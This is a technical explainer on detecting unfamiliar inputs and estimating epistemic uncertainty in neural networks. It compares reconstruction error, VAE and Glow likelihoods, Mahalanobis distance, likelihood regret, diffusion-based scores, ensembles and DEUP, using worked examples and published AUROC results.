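Suppose a network is trained on 100 points near the line y = x. The points are spread evenly from −1 to 1 along the line and scattered across it with a standard deviation of 0.1. Point A is on the line, 10 from the centre of the data and far beyond the last training point. Point B, at (0.5, −0.5), is directly across from the centre, 0.71 from the line.

An autoencoder with a one-number code stores only a point's position along the line. It reconstructs A exactly, but it reconstructs B as the centre of the line, with a squared error of $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, about 50 times the average for the training points.

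For comparison, let the task model be a Bayesian linear regression that predicts an outcome from the two coordinates. The noise has a variance of 0.01, and the prior gives each weight a variance of 1. If the rows of $X$ are the training points, the variance of the predicted average at $x$ is

$$x\left(I + \frac{X^\top X}{0.01}\right)^{-1}x^\top$$

The squared positions of the training points sum to about 34 along the line and 1 across it. The variance is therefore $10^2/(1 + 34/0.01)$, or about 0.03, at A and $0.5/(1 + 1/0.01)$, or about 0.005, at B.

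| | Point A | Point B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre of the data | 10 | 0.71 |
| Squared reconstruction error | 0 | 0.5 |
| Variance of the regression's prediction | 0.03 | 0.005 |

The two methods rank the points in opposite orders. The training data determine the regression's slope along the line quite precisely, but even a small error in the slope matters at a distance of 10. Reconstruction error rises only when an input breaks the pattern that links the two coordinates, as B does. It stays low for A, which follows the pattern into a region without data.

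A has an error of exactly zero if the autoencoder learned the true diagonal. With 100 noisy training points, the learned line would typically be off by about one degree, which gives A a squared error of about 0.03. That is still below the usual 95% threshold for training errors, about 0.04 here.

### Nonlinear autoencoders

Bouman and Heskes extend the proof to a very small nonlinear network. The training points lie exactly on a diagonal, and the code is a single rectified linear unit. The best fit adds a constant that keeps the unit positive for every training point. The unit is then linear for all points farther up the diagonal too, so the network reconstructs them perfectly.

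For less artificial networks they rely on experiments. They sampled 100 points from one Gaussian cluster, 100 from each of two clusters, and 100 around a parabola. Most of their autoencoders had layers of 2, 5, 1, 5 and 2 units. For the parabola they also tried a larger autoencoder, with layers of 2, 100, 20, 1, 20, 100 and 2. They counted a mean squared error below 0.1 as a nearly perfect reconstruction.

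With rectified linear units, the region of nearly perfect reconstruction extended well outside the single cluster, and the error there was lower than in much of the cluster itself. On the parabola, the regions of nearly perfect reconstruction outside the data were even larger. Bouman and Heskes explain that no more units switch on or off beyond the edge of the data, so the network computes a linear function there. Hein and colleagues used the same property to show that classifiers become confident far from their data.

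Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, largely avoided the problem when the data formed one cluster. But with two clusters, the error was low in a strip between them, where there was no data. Sigmoid units also make deep networks hard to train, so switching to them isn't a general solution.

The image experiment used a convolutional autoencoder with two layers in the encoder, two in the decoder and a code of two numbers. Such a small code rules out the explanation some researchers give for good reconstructions of anomalies, that too large a code lets the network copy any input. Bouman and Heskes decoded each point on a grid of codes into an image, passed the image through the autoencoder again, and looked for images with a low reconstruction error.

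For a network trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7, an image that resembles none of the three had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. (These errors must be sums over pixels, because a mean squared difference between brightnesses from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 1.) For a network trained on 0 and 1, a blend of the two digits had an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the training images.

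These images show that failures exist, but they don't show that failures are common. Bouman and Heskes searched for them among the decoder's own outputs, where a low error is most likely. Whether they found any depended on the digits and the random seed. Some low-error regions disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. One low-error region at the edge of the data contained slanted versions of the digit 1, which an autoencoder should reconstruct well.

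They recommend running such a search before relying on an autoencoder. For codes too large for a grid, the search for images could use an optimiser instead.

### Penalising a distant code

Unlike a plain autoencoder, a VAE penalizes codes far from the training codes, through the Kullback–Leibler term in its loss. One possible fix is therefore to score inputs by the full VAE loss.

The repair works on points A and B. A linear VAE is equivalent to probabilistic PCA, a Gaussian model (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021, *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*). When it is fitted to the 100 training points, the loss at A is about 147, leaving out terms that are the same for both inputs. The Kullback–Leibler term contributes 143 and reconstruction contributes 4. (The prior pulls the code slightly towards the centre, so A's squared error is 0.09 rather than 0.) The loss at B is 25, all from reconstruction.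 Both losses are far above the training average of about 1, and A now ranks first.

The same repair failed on photographs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) compared the likelihoods that several kinds of model gave to familiar and unfamiliar images. Most of their experiments used Glow, a network of invertible steps whose likelihoods can be computed exactly. They report likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods on average to street photographs of house numbers from SVHN (2.39) than to new CIFAR-10 photographs (3.46). Similarly, a Glow trained on pictures of clothing averaged 1.83 on handwritten digits and 2.96 on clothing.

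VAEs also gave higher likelihoods to the foreign images in both pairs. *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) repeated the test and measured 4.12 for photographs versus 3.63 for house numbers, and 3.20 for clothing versus 2.18 for digits. When used to detect foreign images, these likelihoods had an AUROC of about 0.2 on each pair, far worse than guessing. The VAEs also reconstructed the foreign images surprisingly well.

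Yoon and colleagues compared reconstruction error with likelihood for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Foreign images | Reconstruction error | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| House numbers | 0.191 | 0.185 |
| Faces | 0.662 | 0.684 |
| Clothing | 0.700 | 0.767 |
| Random noise | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Likelihood, which takes the distance of the code into account, did hardly any better than reconstruction error alone. Changing the weight of the Kullback–Leibler term in training didn't help either. When Xiao and colleagues varied it from a tenth to ten times its normal value, the AUROC of the likelihood on house numbers stayed between 0.15 and 0.19.

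### Why simple images look familiar

The order of the rows in the table suggests that image simplicity is the reason. The VAE scores plain grey images, the simplest, as the most familiar and always flags random noise as unfamiliar.

Nalisnick and colleagues found that house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have roughly the same average pixel values, but that the house numbers vary less around them, with variances 11% to 21% lower in the three colour channels. A Gaussian model shows how much such a difference can matter. Suppose the model gives each of the 3,072 numbers in a 32 by 32 colour image an independent Gaussian distribution with a variance of 1, and that this fits the training images exactly. Foreign images with the same mean but a variance of 0.8 lie closer to the centre, so their log-likelihood is higher by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.2 \times 3{,}072$, or about 307, on average.

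Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar formula for a restricted version of Glow and found that it predicts the higher likelihood of house numbers for any setting of the weights. They also confirmed its prediction that moving pixel values towards mid-grey raises an image's likelihood. The formula doesn't cover VAEs, but their reconstruction error should also be lower on images with little contrast or detail, because the decoder has less to get wrong.

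This also explains why the failure occurs in only one direction. A Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers. An autoencoder trained on simple images can therefore detect complex ones well, but a user who tested only that case would wrongly expect an autoencoder trained on complex images to detect simple ones too.

### Measuring the distance of the code directly

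The prior of a VAE is the same in every direction, whereas the training codes may form an elongated cloud. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, measured the distance from the cloud itself. If the training codes have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the Mahalanobis distance of a code $z$ is

$$D_M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)^\top}$$

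When the code is a single number, this distance is how many standard deviations the code lies from the mean. Denouden and colleagues divided the distance and the reconstruction error each by its standard deviation on held-out familiar inputs, then added the results. In the two-point example, A scores about 34 and B about 35, while training points average 2.4, so the combined score flags both as unfamiliar.

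They trained a plain autoencoder on one handwritten digit at a time and used the other nine as unfamiliar inputs. The combined score raised the AUROC over reconstruction error alone for eight of the ten digits, for instance from 0.861 to 0.912 for the digit 3. The AUROC fell for the other two, by 0.001 for the digit 1 and from 0.920 to 0.802 for the digit 5.

The combined score also worked better than reconstruction error with larger codes. For models trained on the digit 2, enlarging the code from 4 numbers to 64 lowered the AUROC of reconstruction error from 0.900 to 0.696 but raised that of the combined score from 0.918 to 0.937. Both scores did badly when the code was nearly as large as the image.

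A single mean and covariance suit training data with one kind of image. If the codes form two separate groups, the mean lies in the empty space between them, and codes near it get the smallest distances. The blend of 0 and 1 that Bouman and Heskes found lay between two such groups. Training data with photographs of many kinds of object are even harder to fit this way. For a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues measured an AUROC for latent Mahalanobis distance of 0.279 on house numbers and 0.027 on digits.

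### Likelihood regret

Xiao and colleagues proposed a different repair, which uses the VAE's training objective, the ELBO, but compares each image only with itself. Their score, likelihood regret, measures how much better the VAE could explain an image if the encoder gave the best possible code for it. It takes three steps:

1. Compute the ELBO with the trained encoder and decoder.
2. Keep the decoder fixed and adjust the mean and standard deviation of the code for this one image until the ELBO stops rising.
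3. Subtract the first ELBO from the second.

If $\tau$ stands for the mean and standard deviation of the code, $\phi^*$ for the trained encoder's weights and $\theta^*$ for the decoder's, the score is

$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \max_\tau \mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*,\tau) - \mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*,\phi^*)$$

The encoder's code for a familiar image should already be close to the best one, so the score is small. The encoder was not trained on unfamiliar images, so its code for one may be further from the best, which would make the score larger. Subtracting the two values also removes much of the advantage of simple images, since their ELBO is high both before and after the adjustment.

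The second step can adjust the encoder's weights instead of the code, and this version usually did slightly better. Adjusting the decoder as well ruined the score, because the decoder could then learn to reproduce any single image. On clothing and digits, the AUROC fell from 0.988 to 0.124. The following table gives the AUROC for the version that adjusts the encoder's weights, using a VAE trained on CIFAR-10.

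| Foreign images | Likelihood | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.008 | 0.998 |
| House numbers | 0.193 | 0.875 |
| Single colour | 0.258 | 0.974 |
| Faces | 0.465 | 0.714 |
| Scenes | 0.494 | 0.691 |
| Random noise | 1 | 0.994 |

The repair removed the inversions, but it still performed only modestly on faces and scenes. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to those images having textures similar to the training photographs. The adjustment took about as long as their likelihood estimate, less than 0.3 seconds per image on average, which would be too slow for live video.

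Likelihood regret relies on the encoder producing worse codes for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. In the two-point example, the linear VAE's encoder is a linear function that gives the best code for every input, even at a distance of 10, so the regret is zero at both A and B. The good results on images therefore depend on how the nonlinear encoders in these experiments happened to generalise.

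### Training the autoencoder to fail elsewhere

Ordinary training lowers the error on training inputs but does nothing to raise it anywhere else. The normalised autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues adds that pressure by turning the reconstruction error $\ell(x)$ into a probability density:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-\ell(x)/T}}{\Omega}, \qquad \Omega = \int e^{-\ell(x)/T}\,dx$$

The temperature $T$ sets how quickly the density falls as the error rises. Since the total probability must be 1, the error cannot be low everywhere. The linear autoencoder in the two-point example has zero error along an infinite line. This would make $\Omega$ infinite, so the autoencoder does not define a probability distribution. Yoon and colleagues show that the linear version of their model is a Gaussian distribution, whose density falls with distance from the mean in every direction.

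Computing $\Omega$ for images is impractical, so each training step draws samples from the model's current distribution, lowers the error on training images and raises it on the samples. If the autoencoder reconstructs an image unlike the training data well, that image has a high density under the model, so the sampler is likely to find something similar. The sampler starts from images the decoder can produce and moves towards lower error, with some random noise. Samplers that started from training images or random noise missed some of the regions where the error was wrongly low, or gave poor densities.

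For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.963 on plain grey images, 0.920 on house numbers and 0.887 on faces. The method also helped when an unfamiliar image could be built from parts of familiar ones. When the digit 1 was left out of training, the AUROC was 0.919, compared with 0.391 for a VAE's reconstruction error and 0.131 for a plain autoencoder's.

This is the most direct of the repairs, and after training, computing the score still takes only one pass through the network. But training takes much more computation because every step runs the sampler, and for larger images Yoon and colleagues had to train an ordinary autoencoder first. They also used a separate foreign dataset to choose the settings. The guarantee depends on the sampler, since training does not correct a false low-error region that the sampler never reaches.

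### Reconstruction with diffusion models

Much of the recent work on this problem uses diffusion models instead of VAEs. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. To score a new image, one adds noise to it, has the network restore it, and measures the reconstruction error. The amount of noise matters, so *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares several levels.

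Better image models still do not reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists results for a diffusion method that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset, the method's AUROC was 0.992 on house numbers, where VAEs had failed badly, but only 0.557 on faces and 0.604 on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects. Each image took about 10,000 passes through the network.

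The same comparison includes Mahalanobis distance in the features of DINOv3, a large pretrained image network. This distance measures how unusual an image is relative to the familiar collection, and it scored 0.990, 1.000 and 0.923 on the three tests with a single pass. Like the error of a separate VAE, it doesn't depend on what the task model has learned.

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove that reconstruction error can be lower on foreign images even with an ideal diffusion model. Let $V_p$ be the average error that remains when the best possible denoiser for familiar images works on familiar images, and let $V_q$ be the same for foreign images with their own best denoiser. Using the familiar denoiser on foreign images adds a further error $M$, which is never negative. The average reconstruction errors then differ by

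$$\text{foreign} - \text{familiar} = (V_q - V_p) + M$$

If foreign images are easy enough to denoise, the first part is negative and outweighs $M$.

A one-pixel example shows this. Let familiar values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, foreign values a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25, and the added noise a variance of 1. The best denoiser for familiar values halves the noisy value, so its average squared error is 0.50 on familiar values and 0.31 on foreign ones. The difference $V_q - V_p$ is $0.20 - 0.50 = -0.30$, and $M$ is only 0.11. The failure has the same cause as in the Gaussian calculation for house numbers, and no amount of training on familiar data would correct it.

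Javid and colleagues therefore add a second signal: how strongly an intermediate layer of the diffusion model reacts to small changes in the noisy image. They choose the layer where this signal best separates familiar images from rotated and flipped copies, so they don't need images from another dataset. On a benchmark of 12 pairs of datasets, combining the two signals gave an average AUROC about 0.06 higher than the best competing method.

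### When sampled networks agree far from the data

Sampling can fail in a corresponding way, when the sampled networks give similar predictions for an input that none of them has learned. In the two-point example, this happens if five linear regressions without a prior start from different random weights and train on the same 100 points. The points determine a single best fit, so all five reach the same weights and their predictions at A are identical. Random restarts produce different predictions only where training leaves the weights undetermined, and training a small model may determine all of them. Retraining the regressions on resampled points restores a variance of about 0.03, as in the Bayesian version.

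Even the Bayesian variance covers only the functions the model can represent. If the true outcome rose steadily up to a distance of 1 along the line and then stayed level at 1, the regression would predict about 10 at A, with a standard deviation of 0.17. The prediction would be about 9 too high, but the samples would still agree closely because each one is a straight line and can't level off.

Large networks leave much more undetermined, but classifiers with rectified linear units give confident predictions far from their training data. If the members of an ensemble favour the same class in some direction, their predictions become almost identical as the distance grows. With two classes, for example, this happens even if the gap between the class scores grows by 0.2 per unit of distance in one member and by 1 in another.

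| Distance | Probability from each member | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 and 0.73 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.88 and 0.99995 | 0.043 |
| 50 | both at least 0.9999 | below 0.0001 |

The score rises at first and then falls to almost zero. It would have approached its maximum of 0.69 if the members had favoured opposite classes. If five members each predicted one of two classes independently and at random, all five would agree one time in 16, or one time in 10,000 with ten classes. Real members share data and architecture, so their predictions are not independent, and false agreement should be more common than these figures suggest.

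Dropout can give an unfamiliar image a low score for a simpler reason, which is that the image activates few units. In the earlier example, 100 units that each contributed 0.1 to an output gave it a standard deviation of 0.33 at a dropout rate of 10%. If an unfamiliar image activates only four of these units, the standard deviation falls to 0.07, because switching off a unit that already outputs zero changes nothing. Bouman and Heskes cite Zhou's 2022 proposal that autoencoders reconstruct unfamiliar images well because those images produce smaller activations. If the images also produce smaller activations in task models, they would tend to get low scores from both reconstruction error and dropout.

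Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed letters to digit classifiers, and Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori used a wavy curve. Both groups found partial rather than complete failure, but neither measured how often all the members of an ensemble are confidently wrong in the same way.

Sampling also fails if it only averages a misleading score. Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glow models from different starting weights and averaged their likelihoods. Images of house numbers still received a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 training photographs, by almost the same margin as before. This follows from their formula, in which the lower variance of the house-number images gives them a higher likelihood under every setting of the weights. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato cite the result as a reason to measure how much the models' likelihoods differ, as their Bayesian VAE does, instead of averaging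 them.

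## Does a high score mean missing knowledge?

An input can also get a high score when the model has seen thousands like it. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), who introduced RND in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, attribute prediction error to four causes. One is a shortage of similar training examples, which they equate with epistemic uncertainty. The others are randomness in the target, misspecification (necessary information is missing or the model is too limited to fit the target), and training that fails to find the best predictor the model could represent. These causes usually act together, and the size of an error doesn't show how much each contributed.

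### Errors on familiar inputs

Sensor noise raises reconstruction error because a short code can't store most of it. Suppose a camera adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of an image's 12,288 numbers. A linear autoencoder with a code of 32 numbers can reproduce only 32/12,288 of the noise's variance, or 0.26%. The rest adds about $0.1^2 = 0.01$ to the mean squared error. If a familiar scene would have an error of 0.001 without noise, its total error is 0.011. An unfamiliar scene might have an error of 0.008 without noise. If a better camera photographs it with a noise level of 0.01, its total error is 0.0081, so the familiar scene gets the higher score.

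This noise isn't the task model's aleatoric uncertainty either, because aleatoric uncertainty concerns the outcome $y$ once the input is known. A grainy photograph may show a face quite clearly, so reconstruction error can be sensitive to noise that doesn't matter for the task. Label noise, the kind people usually worry about, has no effect on the reconstruction error of a separate VAE, because the VAE never uses the labels.

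Fine texture has a similar effect. Even with unlimited training data, the average squared error of PCA is the sum of the variances in the directions it discards. If patches of grass vary in four directions, with variances of 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, a code of two numbers leaves an error of 1.0. A third number would halve the error. A VAE can also discard texture when its code has unused dimensions. In the linear case with a fixed decoder variance $s^2$, training drops every direction whose variance is below $s^2$, because storing it would increase the Kullback–Leibler term by more than it reduced the reconstruction term. A larger code and a smaller $s^2$ would preserve more texture, but Denouden and colleagues found that larger codes made reconstruction error a worse detector of unfamiliar digits.

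Training can also stop too early or settle on poor weights. Another run on the same data might then lower the error.

Burda and colleagues designed RND to avoid two of these problems. Its target is a fixed network, so it always gives the same output for the same input. The predictor can have the same architecture as the target, so some setting of its weights fits exactly, though training may still fail to find it. To check that the error depends on the amount of data, they trained predictors on images of zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit, keeping the total number of images the same. Predictors trained on more images of the other digit had lower error on new images of it. The closest evidence for VAEs is the experiment with photographs of skin, where a skin tone's share of the data explained only part of the difference in reconstruction error.

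### The noisy television

A standard example of randomness in the target comes from exploration research. A program explores a maze and gets a reward wherever it predicts the next image badly, which should draw it to unfamiliar places. The maze contains a television showing static. If each pixel is black (0) or white (1) at random, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every visit. The error in an unexplored corridor might start at 0.3 but fall to 0.01 after a few visits. The highest reward in the maze is then at the television, so the program stays in front of it.

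Burda and colleagues present this as a thought experiment and don't measure how long a program would watch. But the problem is real for methods that predict the next observation. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) notes that most of these methods learn deterministic models, which can limit their use in environments with randomness.

An autoencoder differs slightly because its target is the image it receives. The input contains all of the static, but the code is too small to hold it, so the decoder's lowest-error output on average is again grey. A television showing static across a tenth of a photograph would add about 0.025 to the mean squared error, twice the alarm threshold in the earlier face-detection example. This error would remain even if every training photograph contained such a television.

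One remedy is to reward the program for how much its prediction improves after it sees a new example. This improvement is zero for static and positive for the corridor. The method comes close to the definition of epistemic uncertainty as what more data would remove, but Burda and colleagues point out that such methods take a lot of computation and are hard to scale. RND takes less computation but lacks that direct connection to the definition. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* objects that an RND score is a distance with no natural unit, and that nobody can predict how fast it will fall with repeated visits. A score twice as high therefore doesn't mean that twice as much data is missing.

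### How much of the score is image complexity

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, measured how strongly an image's content affects its score, regardless of training. They used Glow and PixelCNN++, which predicts an image one pixel at a time. They measured complexity by the size of the image file after lossless compression with ordinary formats such as PNG.

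Serrà and colleagues measured the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood across images from all their datasets. It was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and below −0.75 for models trained on pictures of clothing. Squaring these values shows that compressed size accounts for at least 81% and 56% of the variation in log-likelihood, respectively. A PNG compressor contains no information about either training set. They conclude that compressed size would detect images from other datasets about as well, or as badly, as the likelihood does.

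They also varied only the complexity of the images. They took images of random noise and averaged the pixels in blocks 2, 4, 8, 16 and finally 32 pixels wide, which made each image a single colour. The log-likelihood rose with each increase in block size, although the model had not been trained on any of these images.

The high correlations come from pooling very different datasets, from plain colours to noise, and might be lower among photographs of one kind. Neither model is a VAE, but the VAE that Yoon and colleagues tested also gave plain grey images the lowest errors and noise the highest. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity strongly affects the parts of diffusion models' training objective that involve little added noise.

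If complexity inflates the score by a measurable amount, one can subtract it. Serrà and colleagues define

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

where $L(x)$ is the compressed size and both terms are in bits per dimension. A plain foreign image might cost the model 2 bits and the compressor 1, for a score of 1. A familiar photograph might cost the model 3.5 bits and the compressor 5, for a score of −1.5. The photograph is more complex, but the model encodes it better than a general-purpose compressor does, which is evidence that the model has learned something about such images. The table gives the AUROC for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

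| Images compared with the training images | Negative log-likelihood | After subtracting complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Single colour | 0.024 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 |
| Faces | 0.621 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.564 | 0.618 |

The correction nearly always helped, although the PixelCNN++ result for CIFAR-100 was only 0.535. The last row should be close to 0.5, because those photographs come from the same source as the training data. It is 0.618, so the corrected score partly reflects whether the model trained on that particular image.

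### Whose ignorance the error measures

Even if noise and image complexity did not affect it, reconstruction error would measure what the autoencoder has not learned about the image, whereas the user needs to know what the task model has not learned about the outcome. Mean squared error gives every pixel the same weight. If unfamiliar wallpaper fills 80% of a photograph, unusual eyes fill 2%, and both have an error of 0.05, the wallpaper adds 0.04 to the total and the eyes add 0.001. The wallpaper therefore counts forty times as much, although a face detector's output may depend on the eyes and not on the wallpaper.

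Conversely, an image can be easy to reconstruct but hard to classify. Two kinds of mushroom, one of them poisonous, may differ in a faint ring on the stem. An autoencoder can reconstruct either kind almost perfectly while a classifier trained on too few labelled examples confuses them.

Sharing the encoder with the task model, as Capsa does, helps in some of these cases. Suppose the shared encoder gives a photograph of a cat the same code as a photograph of a dog. The classifier then predicts "dog" and the decoder reconstructs a dog, so the reconstruction error is high and correctly flags the prediction as unreliable. A separate VAE has its own encoder, so it might reconstruct the cat well and give a low error even though the classifier is wrong.

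But suppose the shared encoder gives an image of a dog in front of unfamiliar wallpaper the same code as one of a dog in front of a plain wall. The prediction is correct, but the reconstruction error is again high because the decoder draws the plain wall. A high error means that the code lost some detail, but not necessarily detail the prediction needed. The better a classifier is at discarding irrelevant detail, the more false alarms an attached decoder could produce, although Capsa's joint training limits the effect.

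Sharing also leaves out the task model's last layer. If the code distinguishes the two mushrooms but that layer puts the boundary between them in the wrong place, the prediction will be wrong even though the reconstruction is good.

### Errors that every ensemble member shares

Disagreement between ensemble members comes from the task model's own predictions, so it doesn't respond to details the model ignores, such as wallpaper. But it misses errors that all the members share. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) point out in *DEUP* that more data might correct such errors, so they count as epistemic uncertainty.

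Their illustration fits a Gaussian process (a Bayesian model) to points between 0 and 0.5 and between 1.5 and 2. In the gap, the true curve lay far outside the model's uncertainty band. After they added five more points, the standard deviation was almost zero everywhere, so a program using it to choose where to sample next would not have prioritized the gap.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman studied the same failure in deep ensembles. Their 2025 paper, *Position*, uses a curve that completes more than seven waves between 0 and 0.4 and then becomes smooth. The noise is tiny on the left and grows towards the right. An estimator should report high epistemic uncertainty on the left, where the curve is hard to learn, but the ensemble's estimate there was low. Regularisation, the pressure in training towards simple functions, made all the members miss the true curve there in a similar way, so they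 agreed.

The missing uncertainty appeared in the aleatoric estimate instead. A variance output learns the typical size of the squared error, which includes systematic error as well as noise:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat{f}(x))^2\big] = \sigma^2(x) + \big(\hat{f}(x)-f(x)\big)^2$$

At $x = 0.3$ the true noise variance is 0.008. If every member's prediction is 0.5 too low, the variance output should approach $0.008 + 0.25 = 0.258$. The user would conclude that the data is noisy and that collecting more is pointless, although a better fit would remove nearly all of the error. Reconstruction error would not have helped here, because each input is a single number, which an autoencoder with a one-number code can copy exactly. The reconstruction error could therefore be zero along the whole curve.

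Jiménez and colleagues also trained 200 networks, on 20 freshly drawn datasets with ten random starts each, to measure how much predictions vary. The ten-member ensemble captured only the variation between random starts, so it underestimated the total. Every other sampling method they tried also underestimated it, including ensembles trained on resampled data. Jain and Bates had found that random starts account for most of the bootstrap estimate on four classification tasks. The two findings are compatible because the bootstrap estimate can be too low.

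Sampling scores also respond to noise. In their *Position* paper, which includes the example of the coin with two candidate models, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues with many kinds of estimator. The rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.8 and 0.999. Both kinds of estimate predicted disagreement among human labellers about equally well, and they were also about equally good at detecting out-of-distribution images.

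Some correlation between the two estimates is legitimate, because noise makes the average harder to learn. In the example of the poor instrument, doubling the scatter would also double the error in the average, and that error is epistemic. But when the correlation is close to 1, the two estimates carry almost the same information.

### Predicting the avoidable loss

Lahlou and colleagues propose measuring epistemic uncertainty by how much worse the task model does than the best possible predictor. For an input $x$, let $R(f,x)$ be the expected loss of the task model $f$, and let $f^*$ be the predictor with the lowest expected loss that any function could achieve. The epistemic uncertainty is the excess risk:

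$$\mathrm{ER}(f,x) = R(f,x) - R(f^*,x)$$

Aleatoric uncertainty is the part of the risk that remains even with $f^*$. With squared loss, it equals the noise variance, and the excess risk is the squared distance between the prediction and the true average.

Three ensemble members might predict 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 for an input whose target has a true average of 7 and a noise variance of 4. The expected squared error of their average, 10, is $4 + (10-7)^2 = 13$. Subtracting the unavoidable 4 leaves an excess risk of 9, but the variance of the three predictions is only about 0.03. If all three predictions were 3 lower, the variance would be the same but the excess risk would be zero.

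The same thing happens in classification. If the true probability of a class is 0.9 and every member gives it 0.5, the mutual information is zero. The expected log loss is 0.693 nats, of which 0.325 is unavoidable, so the excess risk is 0.368.

Nobody knows the true average of a real outcome, so the excess risk needs an estimate. Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP) trains a second model, the error predictor, in three steps:

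1. Run the trained task model on labelled examples that it did not train on, and record its loss on each.
2. Train the error predictor to predict that loss from the input.
3. Subtract an estimate of the noise from the predicted loss.

The noise estimate can come from repeated measurements of the same input, such as several runs of a laboratory assay. Without repeated measurements, Lahlou and colleagues set the estimate to zero. The score then still includes the noise, so it is only an upper bound on epistemic uncertainty. Reconstruction error has the same defect.

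DEUP becomes harder to apply when the task model keeps learning. Once an example joins the training set, the model's error on it falls, and the error predictor's target is out of date. Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the error predictor extra inputs that describe the current training set, mainly an estimate of how densely the data covers the area around $x$ and the variance of a sampling-based model. The error predictor was unreliable without such inputs. DEUP thus depends on older uncertainty scores and learns from observed errors how much weight to give each one. A user could also add reconstruction error as an input.

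DEUP was tested mostly on tasks in which a program chooses what to try next. One task was to find the highest point of a bumpy function in ten dimensions from 20 starting points. A search guided by a Gaussian process got stuck on lower peaks, while DEUP reached the top in all three runs. On a simple control task, balancing a pole on a cart, DEUP made fewer mistakes while learning than dropout and an ensemble-based method did. For a model of drug combinations, DEUP's predicted errors also followed the actual errors more closely than ensemble and dropout uncertainty did.

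An experiment with images bears most directly on what a score measures. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 was tested on images of house numbers, for which the correct answer was "none of the classes". The error predictor learned about unfamiliar images without using another dataset. Some CIFAR-10 classes were left out of training, and the losses on those classes were recorded. The table gives each score's rank correlation with the loss on the house numbers, and its AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs.

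| Score | Rank correlation with loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.287 | 0.894 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.381 | 0.933 |
| DEUP | 0.426 | 0.933 |

DEUP and the ensemble detect foreign images equally well, but DEUP is better at ranking them by how badly the classifier handles them. AUROC alone would not have shown that difference. But all three correlations are modest, and training DEUP took about as much computation as training an ensemble of five.

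DEUP shifts part of the problem to its error predictor, which is itself a trained model and can be wrong about inputs unlike those whose errors it was trained on. Holding back whole classes lets the predictor be trained on errors for unfamiliar objects but not, for instance, on those caused by a faulty camera.

### What should count as epistemic uncertainty

Whether a high reconstruction error on cluttered or textured images is a fault depends on the definition of epistemic uncertainty. Lolla and colleagues and the MIT exercise share a broad definition that includes inputs that are hard to learn. Under that definition, images a network handles badly should score high, however many similar images it was trained on. Someone deciding when to hand a case to a person has good reason to prefer the broad definition, since the prediction is unreliable whatever the cause. Someone deciding which examples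 to collect would want a narrower definition that covers only the uncertainty more data would remove, because collecting more of these images would waste money.

The disagreement over hard inputs is part of a wider one about how to classify error from a misspecified model. Suppose $y = x^2$ exactly, with $x$ spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the model can fit only straight lines. The best line is flat, at 1/3, and its average squared error is 0.089 even with unlimited data. Kirchhof and colleagues describe one school that counts this error as aleatoric, because no amount of data removes it within the chosen kind of model, and another that counts it as epistemic, because a curved model would remove it. They also cite a view that "epistemic" and "aleatoric" are only labels for the uncertainty a practitioner does and doesn't intend to reduce.

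Lahlou and colleagues belong to the second school because a neural network uses more of its capacity as it gets more data, so new examples can reduce errors that looked like limits of the model. But their definition oddly counts all reconstruction error as avoidable, even error from sensor noise, because a network that simply copied its input would have no error. That network would be useless for detecting anything. An autoencoder is informative because its code is limited, and the same limit causes its errors on texture and noise.

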